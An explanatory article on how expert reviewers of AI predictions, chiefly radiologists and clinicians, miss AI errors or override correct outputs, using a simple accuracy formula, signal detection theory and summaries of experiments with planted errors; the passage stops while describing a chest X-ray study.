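# When experts check AI predictions and are themselves wrong: missed errors, mistaken corrections and partial corrections

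## What a human reviewer adds, and when review lowers accuracy

In expert review of AI predictions, a trained person checks a model's output and changes whatever looks wrong before anyone acts on it. Hospitals use it in diagnosis, and public bodies use it in decisions about custody, benefits or job support. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

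*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which an AI tool checks a computed tomography (CT) scan of a patient's head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reviews the images and the tool's output and decides, under time pressure, whether to intervene. If the clinician spots a bleed that the tool missed, the review spares the patient a delayed diagnosis. But the patient may undergo an unnecessary procedure if the clinician overrules the tool when it correctly reports no bleed.

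A *reviewer* is a person who sees a model's output and can accept or change it, and an expert is a reviewer trained in the task. To judge whether the model or the reviewer was right, researchers need a *reference standard*, an answer they treat as true, such as a biopsy result or a panel's verdict.

The case for expert review usually assumes that the expert sees when the model is wrong and corrects it accurately. Five radiology societies, in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, note that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that reader and tool will catch each other's errors. Even if both assumptions held, the expert could still change an answer the model got right. Gaube and colleagues count this among the dangers of oversight, which can itself introduce inaccuracies.

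*Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting or discounting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. All these terms describe behavior, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is an action and not an attitude. A radiologist who distrusts the tool but signs off its wrong report at the end of a long shift is therefore still overrelying on it. Explanations for such behavior include lack of time and *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself.

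The problem is older than AI advice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how employers in the process industries installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operators, then asked the operators to check that it was working. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios with faulty automated aids, and described automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the aid gives no warning, from commission errors, where people follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers later documented the same bias in clinical decision support. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports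 that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

### The accuracy of a reviewed output

How much review adds depends on four numbers. The model's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its outputs that are right. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer changes. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of those changes that make the output right. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of the model's right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The calculations that follow are simple arithmetic and aren't taken from any published study.

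Of all outputs, a share *a* is right before review. The reviewer spoils a fraction *f* of these, which leaves *a*(1 − *f*). The remaining share, 1 − *a*, is wrong. The reviewer changes a fraction *d* of it and lands on the right answer in a fraction *r* of those changes, which adds (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r*. So:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r*

Subtracting *a* gives the gain from review, (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r* − *a*·*f*. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more outputs than they spoil. On a task with two possible answers, *r* equals 1, because a reviewer who rejects the wrong answer has only the right one left. With more possible answers, a reviewer can notice an error and still replace it with a different one.

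Suppose a model is right on 90% of scans, and a physician reviewing its answers detects half of its errors (*d* = 0.5), corrects 80% of those (*r* = 0.8) and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers (*f* = 0.05). Out of 1,000 scans, the model gets 100 wrong. The physician changes 50 of those answers and corrects 40, but also overrides 45 of the model's 900 right answers. Review therefore leaves 895 right answers, lowering accuracy from 90% to 89.5%. Fewer than half of the physician's 95 changes are right, even though nothing in their record looks careless.

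The break-even false override rate, at which review neither helps nor harms, is (1 − *a*)·*d*·*r* / *a*. Here it is 0.04 / 0.90, or 4.4%. If the model were right on 99% of scans and the physician detected and repaired errors at the same rates, it would be 0.4%, so one mistaken override in every 250 right answers would cancel the benefit of review. The table keeps *d* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.8 throughout.

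| Model's accuracy | Break-even false override rate | Accuracy after review if *f* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17.1% | 78.5% |
| 80% | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 94.5% |

A more accurate model leaves the reviewer fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. The condition for a gain can also be written as *d*·*r* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*). If the model is 90% accurate, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to repair a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If it is 99% accurate, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. The physician in the example has a ratio of 8, which is enough to improve a model only if its accuracy is below about 88.9%.

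The table holds the physician's rates fixed while the model improves, but a real reviewer's rates may change. Reviewers may learn to override a better model less often, which lowers *f*. But trusting the model more can also lower *d*. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor automatic equipment poorly once it had run acceptably for a long period. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how observers tell a signal from noise. In that theory *d* corresponds to a hit rate and *f* to a false-alarm rate, and an observer who becomes readier to report a signal raises both. A hospital that urges its physicians to be more suspicious of the tool should therefore expect both rates to rise. In the example, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.7 yields 16 more repairs per 1,000 scans, but a rise in *f* of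 1.8 percentage points would cancel them.

Accuracy also weights all errors equally, but clinicians do not. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the example, the physician corrects 40 wrong outputs and makes 45 correct ones wrong, so review still reduces total harm if the average error corrected would have done more than 1.125 times as much harm as the average error introduced. This seems likely if most of the corrections are bleeds that the tool missed and most of the false overrides lead only to a second look. A fall in accuracy therefore does not prove that a hospital should abolish review, but the hospital needs to find out which errors its physicians remove and which they add.

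### Three experiments in the formula's terms

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports enough data to try the formula on real readers. In the study, 92 radiologists scored both breasts on 15 mammography examinations, using categories 1 to 5 of BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. The researchers wrote the suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a real AI, and made 8 of the 30 wrong on purpose, so *a* was 73%. The radiologists scored correctly in 78% of cases when the suggestion was right, so *f* was about 22%. They scored correctly in 28% of cases when it was wrong, so *d*·*r* was 28%. With these values, the formula predicts an overall accuracy of 65%, and the researchers measured 64%.

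That is nine points below the accuracy of the suggestions alone. With *d*·*r* at 0.28, the break-even false override rate was about 10%, and the radiologists' rate was more than double that. When they departed from a suggestion, they were right 30% of the time.

The researchers chose the 73%, however, so the shortfall is weak evidence of how a marketed tool would compare with its readers. Radiologists also saw a suggestion only if they clicked a button, which they did in 84% of tasks, so the formula counts some readings as overrides even though the reader never saw the advice. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week. The reference standard was itself human judgement, based on the original clinical reports, which two readers had already checked, and a confirming reading by an independent expert. Most of the planted errors were only one point on the scale, so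 some of the false overrides may be ordinary disagreement between competent readers.

An older aviation experiment came out almost exactly at break-even. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates track a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. They even underrated the aid, estimating its reliability at about 81% when it was 94% for both prompts and correct directives. Still, they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid.

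Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. The aid alone would have scored 88. Skitka does not make that comparison, and it is a rough one, because a student busy with the joystick may overlook a correct prompt rather than override it. On these figures *f* was 5.6%, just under the break-even rate of 6.4%. The aided students scored about five points higher than the unaided students, but less than one point higher than the aid would have scored alone. A study that compares experts only with and without AI would measure the first difference but not the second.

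Overall accuracy can also stay level while the rates of following right recommendations and overriding wrong ones change. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) studied a task with two possible answers and recommendations that were right two times in three. In one condition, each recommendation came with a predicted outcome. Participants then followed more of the right recommendations (83.8%) but seemed to override fewer of the wrong ones (29.1%). The two effects cancelled out, and accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in every condition. Accuracy also depends on which recommendations a person overrides, not just how many. Someone who overrides exactly one third of these recommendations would be 100% accurate if all the overridden ones were wrong, but 33.3% accurate if they were all right.

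For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that researchers evaluate responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. Researchers who do this do not always use the same denominators. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of wrong AI predictions that users switch to, counting only cases where the user first gave a different answer. That measure excludes cases where the person and the model made the same mistake from the start, whereas the formula counts them as errors the reviewer failed to detect.

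### Authority and accuracy

Giving a human the last word is compatible with any values of *d*, *f* and *r*, although organisations often cite it in defence of an AI system. The phrase also conflates causal power with epistemic access, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant change, for instance by overwriting the output. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to see when a change is needed and which one. They call oversight effective only if the human has both, along with self-control and fitting intentions.

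Reviewers do damage when they can overrule a model but can't tell which of its outputs are wrong. If a model is 90% accurate on a two-class task and a reviewer changes one in ten of its outputs at random, accuracy falls to 82%. Some software is built to treat the reviewer as correct. In concept bottleneck models, for example, a person can correct a named feature, and the model takes the correction as true and recomputes its prediction from it.

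Reviewers who can override a model but never do so don't change its accuracy. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS, 2025) gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 introduced a tool for rating suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. As *d* and *f* both approach zero, the reviewed output becomes the same as the model's output, although it is still attributed to a person. Where operators rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

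Bainbridge asked what should happen when person and machine disagree, if the machine is there because human judgement was inadequate: "which of the decisions is to be accepted?" She concluded that the monitor had an impossible task. Under the formula, though, a reviewer can improve on a model that is more accurate than they are, provided they know something about the particular cases on which it fails. A clinician who has examined the patient may have such knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators did identify the errors of automated systems. But general competence at reading scans does not guarantee that a clinician knows anything useful about the cases the model gets wrong.

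## How often experts notice that the AI is wrong

An AI tool that reads mammograms can leave a cancer unmarked or mark a harmless area as suspicious. Experienced readers responded very differently to these two errors in *Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Radiology*, July 2026). Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The tool drew a prompt around any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100.

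The errors were the tool's own, but the researchers chose the cases to include many of them. The tool missed a cancer in 14 cases (false negatives), marked a mammogram with no cancer in another 14 (false positives), and was right about the other 32. The reference standard was pathology or three years of follow-up.

On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they identified) was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. The typical reader therefore found about ten of the 14 unaided and five or six with the tool. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, calls this a "32 percent" difference, but it is a drop of 32 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms.

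On the 14 mammograms with false prompts, median specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. The typical reader using the tool was therefore right in 39% of cases for both kinds of tool error. A study with no unaided round would have reported the same detection rate for both, without showing that readers did better with the tool than without it on these mammograms and much worse on the other set.

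It seems odd that a false prompt should help, but the scores shown with the prompts may explain it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the tool marked three regions, two with a score of 35 and one with 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region on it unaided, but only two did so with the tool. A low score may have reassured them. The order of the rounds may also explain the result. Every reader did the unaided round first, and readers called fewer cases suspicious in the second round whether or not there was a cancer. A general drift towards clearing cases would produce the same pattern, though a drift of this size would be surprising in such experienced readers.

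The eye-tracking data are consistent with readers searching less thoroughly when the tool had marked nothing. On cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. But this rate covers the whole examination, so it doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer itself. The 6% drop in fixation rate is also small compared with the 45% drop in sensitivity. Readers may have looked directly at some of these cancers and judged them harmless.

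*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eye movements of 12 breast-screening radiologists working with and without a similar tool. With the tool, they spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps if the cancer is in a flagged area, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention than it would have without the tool.

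The 39% is not an estimate of what happens in routine screening, because the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, the readers had little experience working with AI, and the study tested one vendor's product.

### Experience

The best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested how radiologists' experience affects their response to wrong suggestions. In it, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

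The last column of the table averages the two published rates, weighted by the test set's 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

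Inexperienced readers corrected 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and changed 20.3% of the right ones to wrong answers, so their overrides were almost unrelated to whether the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced readers overrode right suggestions nearly as often (17.7%) but corrected more than twice as many wrong ones. Even so, their final answers scored only about one point higher than the suggestions.

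The study did not test readers without the AI, so it cannot show how much right suggestions helped and how much wrong ones hurt. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 60% on these mammograms on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have scored only 30%, right suggestions raised it by about 50 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 10. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes accuracy as falling from 79.7% with right suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, but each reader's two figures come from different mammograms, so some of the gap could reflect how hard those mammograms were.

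*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers each judged 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% (19 of 30) without the annotations to 23.3% (7 of 30) with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Because the same readers judged the same scans both times, this comparison isolates the effect of the annotations much better than one between different cases, though each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

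In these experiments, experience protected readers against wrong suggestions and false marks. It helped much less in the eye-tracking study when the tool marked nothing, although the readers had a median of 14 years' practice. This makes sense if experience mainly helps people judge a finding that has been pointed out to them. An expert can recognise that a marked vessel is a harmless variant, but when a mark is missing, they have to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the tool.

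### Explanations and heatmaps

Developers often add explanations, hoping to help reviewers notice when a model is wrong. A common form is a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced the output.

Heatmaps appeared to help radiologists reject wrong AI recommendations in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: unaided, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heatmaps. The researchers changed 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the readers. When readers saw a wrong recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180). With heatmaps, they followed it in 17.8% (32 of 180).

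Some readers who followed the advice might have made the same mistake alone, so the researchers showed some recommendations only after the reader had made an initial assessment. In 33.9% of those cases, the reader started with the right answer and then moved towards the AI's wrong one, which is direct evidence that the advice did harm. Heatmaps reduced this figure to 17.2%.

Two features of the design make the benefit of heatmaps uncertain. The heatmap session always came last, when readers had already seen the same cases and become familiar with how the AI behaved. The researchers also altered only the recommended category. If the heatmap still reflected the model's original reading, it would have conflicted with the altered recommendation and revealed the error, whereas the heatmap from a model that is really mistaken matches the mistake. The experience groups were also very small, with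 two readers each. The least experienced readers followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, a difference of seven readings out of 60.

Larger experiments found less benefit. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) randomised 220 physicians reading chest X-rays to one of two kinds of explanation for simulated AI advice. Local explanations highlighted the relevant part of the image, and global explanations compared the image with examples from other patients. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right in 23.6% of cases with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. When the advice was right, those figures were 92.8% and 85.3%. Because the experiment only compared the two formats, it can't show whether either was better than no explanation, or how accurate the physicians would have been without advice.

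*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with and without AI, on vignettes of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a biased one. When clinicians also saw heatmaps showing that the biased model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. The improvement of about two points over biased predictions without heatmaps was not statistically significant.

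This experiment compared clinicians with their own unaided performance, so it gives the clearest estimate here of how much wrong advice harms performance. It also suggests why explanations help less than expected. To use the heatmap, a clinician had to understand that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the diagnosis and then conclude that the model's answer was worthless, and many apparently didn't do both.

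Some of this susceptibility isn't specific to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### Errors in text from language models

Reviewers of text have no image to contradict a false statement in a fluent paragraph. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers gave one group unmodified recommendations and planted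 errors in three of the six recommendations for the other group.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with unmodified recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

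Those averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups saw unmodified advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. This rough estimate is far above the 20% to 45% that Dratsch and colleagues found. One reason may be that the physicians didn't have to look at the advice. About 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

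The trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so the 14 points include both the harm from being misled and the loss of the help that the other group received. Separating the two would require a group that received no advice. Every participant had completed the training, so the trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not how much the training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Cues about the likely accuracy of each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points, but both groups saw the planted errors, so this result doesn't measure how much harm the errors did.

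Detection was lower when physicians edited a draft instead of making a diagnosis. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary-care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The experiment measures the detection rate well, but it had no comparison group writing replies without AI. Physicians who write from scratch have no planted errors to find but may make mistakes of their own, so the experiment can't show whether patients would receive worse replies than before.

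*For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note often remembers the conversation it is supposed to record. Omissions may still be especially hard to spot, according to the same review, since the clinician has to notice that something is missing. Readers similarly had difficulty spotting cancers that the AI had not marked.

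Reviewers can also identify the right answer and still act on the AI's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents in breast imaging with AI risk estimates, some of which conflicted with the true category. Among residents who assigned the correct BI-RADS category despite a conflicting estimate, 19.4% changed the patient's management to match the estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the correct management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Researchers who score only the category would count the residents in the 19.4% as having resisted the AI, even though they chose the wrong management.

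### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones and how willing they are to override. It assumes that the reviewer has some amount of evidence that each output is wrong. Wrong outputs produce more of this evidence on average, but some right outputs produce more than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*.

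The distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written *d′* ("d-prime"). It is a different quantity from the detection rate *d*, and from the share of cancers a reader finds. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which correspond here to *d* and *f*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve. For a reviewer who overrides 50% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, the *z* values are 0 and −1.64, and *d′* is the difference, 1.64. Another reviewer with the same *d′* might override 79% of wrong outputs and 21% of right ones. The second reviewer overrides more readily but is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. A common measure of the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)],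 which is 0.82 for the first reviewer and 0 for the second.

On this measure, the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience helps readers tell wrong AI suggestions from right ones. If only correct repairs count as hits, *d′* was about 0 for inexperienced readers, 0.2 for moderately experienced readers and 0.8 for very experienced readers. These values are somewhat too low, because they leave out cases where a reader replaced a wrong category with another wrong one. All three groups overrode right suggestions at similar rates, so the experienced readers weren't simply more suspicious of the AI.

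The best criterion depends on how often the model is wrong. On a task with two possible answers, where every error does equal harm, the threshold for each override is *a* / (1 − *a*), the same ratio that determines whether review improves accuracy overall. With a 90% accurate model, a reviewer should override only if the evidence would be more than nine times as likely if the output were wrong as if it were right. With a 99% accurate model, it would have to be more than 99 times as likely. The table shows what a reviewer with a *d′* of 1.64 would do if they always used the criterion that maximizes accuracy.

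| Model's accuracy | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Repaired per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 9.1% | 186 | 63 |
| 90% | 30% | 1.5% | 30 | 14 |
| 95% | 17% | 0.45% | 8 | 4 |
| 99% | 2.4% | 0.015% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a 99% accurate model, this reviewer would accept nearly 98% of the model's errors, and overriding it more readily would lower accuracy. A reviewer who catches few errors may therefore be responding sensibly to evidence that is too weak to outweigh the model's good track record, so a low detection rate doesn't prove carelessness.

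But if missing an error does 99 times as much harm as overriding a correct output, the reviewer of the 99% accurate model should go back to catching 79% of errors, even though that means overriding 21% of correct outputs. Few hospitals could sustain that many overrides if each one led to surgery.

Some evidence suggests that readers shift their criterion with frequency, though it concerns the frequency of cancer, not of AI errors. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread mammograms in a set with far more cancers than ordinary screening produces. Without AI, they had markedly higher sensitivity and markedly lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally assessed the same kind of examination in routine screening. The theory predicts this result if readers call more cases suspicious when they see more cancers. But the readers didn't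 see the patients' earlier images, which may also have lowered their specificity, and their decisions affected no real patient.

The experiments with planted errors don't settle whether the theory holds, since each used a single error rate. Those rates were high, from 22% of the drafts in the message study to half of the cases for physicians with flawed diagnostic advice. If the theory holds, readers should detect a smaller share of errors in practice, where good tools fail less often. However, detection depends on how often the reviewer *believes* the tool fails. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row, and their readers had little chance to learn that nearly a third of the later ones would be wrong. A physician who saw a tool fail badly the week before may behave quite differently.

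### When reviewers do catch errors

The strongest field evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from outside medicine. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of an algorithm that scores each family's risk. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and found that call workers were more likely to go against a score if it was wrong, even though overriding some high scores required a supervisor's approval.

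The errors in this study were accidental, the workers didn't know anyone would study them, and their decisions affected real families. In those respects the study is closer to practice than any of the experiments with planted errors. But the researchers judged whether a displayed score was wrong by comparing it with the score the algorithm would have given without the fault. They didn't know what was happening in each family, so a worker who departed from a wrong score didn't necessarily make the right decision.

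The workers also may not have noticed any fault in the scores. They heard the allegations and could look up the family's records. Someone who decides mainly from such information will disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, even if they barely glance at the score. The formula for reviewed accuracy would still count this as detection, because it records only whether the reviewer changes the output. Radiologists in a reading experiment, by contrast, usually have only the image that the AI has already analysed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

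Radiologists can still improve on a weak tool. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared mammograms read first by an AI with mammograms read first by a radiologist. In both cases, a radiologist then made the final decision. The AI alone was 74.0% accurate, and the final decisions after its readings were 80.8% accurate. Almost all of the gain came from dismissing false alarms. Specificity rose from 71.5% to 79.5%, while sensitivity rose only from 83.6% to 85.2%. When the first reader was a radiologist, sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.7%, so second readers seemed to catch many more of the cancers missed by a colleague than of those missed by the AI. The cancers that the AI missed may have been harder to detect, but the eye-tracking study found the same pattern.

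AI support can improve care even when experts rarely notice the tool's errors, provided that the tool misses few cases. The largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would include those that both the reader and the tool had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with standard reading).

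## How experts weigh AI advice against their own judgment

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists as a large health system introduced a tool that flags pulmonary embolisms, blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%.

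The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. The researchers can't tell which, because they compared the tool with the radiologists' reports and had no independent reference standard. Follow-up scans help only a little. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool did not flag. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the tool agreed that the second scan showed no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved the clot.

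Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the tool flagged, while others rejected almost none. Those who opened about a quarter of the tool's alerts by moving their cursor over them agreed with its flags most often, in 91% of cases. Agreement was 81% among those who rarely opened alerts and also among those who opened nearly half of them. Some radiologists therefore seem to have overruled the tool after close inspection, and others without paying it much attention. We would need to know how much weight the tool deserved to say which of them gave it too little.

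### How much weight advice deserves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3:1. The strength of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the patient has the disease divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

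Suppose a patient is as likely to have a disease as not, so the odds start at 1:1. The radiologist sees an image that is three times as likely if the patient is healthy, a ratio of 1:3. On this evidence alone, the probability of disease is 25%. The AI's output is four times as likely if the patient has the disease, a ratio of 4:1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 1:3 × 4:1 = 4:3, a probability of 57%. A radiologist who acts on the more likely diagnosis should now report the disease.

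Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each source can then have its own weight:

log final odds = *v* × log own odds + *w* × log AI likelihood ratio

The radiologist's own odds are those they hold before seeing the AI's output. Both weights equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. If the radiologist gives the AI half the correct weight (*w* = 0.5), its 4:1 counts as only 2:1, because the square root of 4 is 2. The final odds are then 2:3, a 40% probability of disease, so the radiologist reports no disease when full weight would have led them to report disease.

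This radiologist still reports no disease despite good advice, but the advice has done no harm. They would have reported the same without it, and their estimate is now closer to the correct 57%.

Experts can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the radiologist and the AI both treat the same shadow on an X-ray as 3:1 evidence of disease. If the AI's output adds no information beyond what the radiologist has already seen, the probability stays at 75%. A radiologist who treats the two judgments as independent multiplies 3:1 by 3:1 to get 9:1, or 90%. The likelier diagnosis is the same, but at 90% they may skip a confirmatory test that they would have ordered at 75%.

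### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how radiologists weigh AI advice. They had 227 radiologists, most recruited through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several findings. It uses only the image, whereas in some conditions the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

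There were four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with AI predictions, the X-ray with clinical history, and the X-ray with both. For each finding, the radiologists set a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers ran the experiment in three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, with a different 15 in each condition.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
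- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

The repeated readings show how each radiologist's view of the same patient changed with the advice. Before starting, participants read about the model's accuracy and studied its output on 50 example patients. Of those who answered the survey at the end, 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

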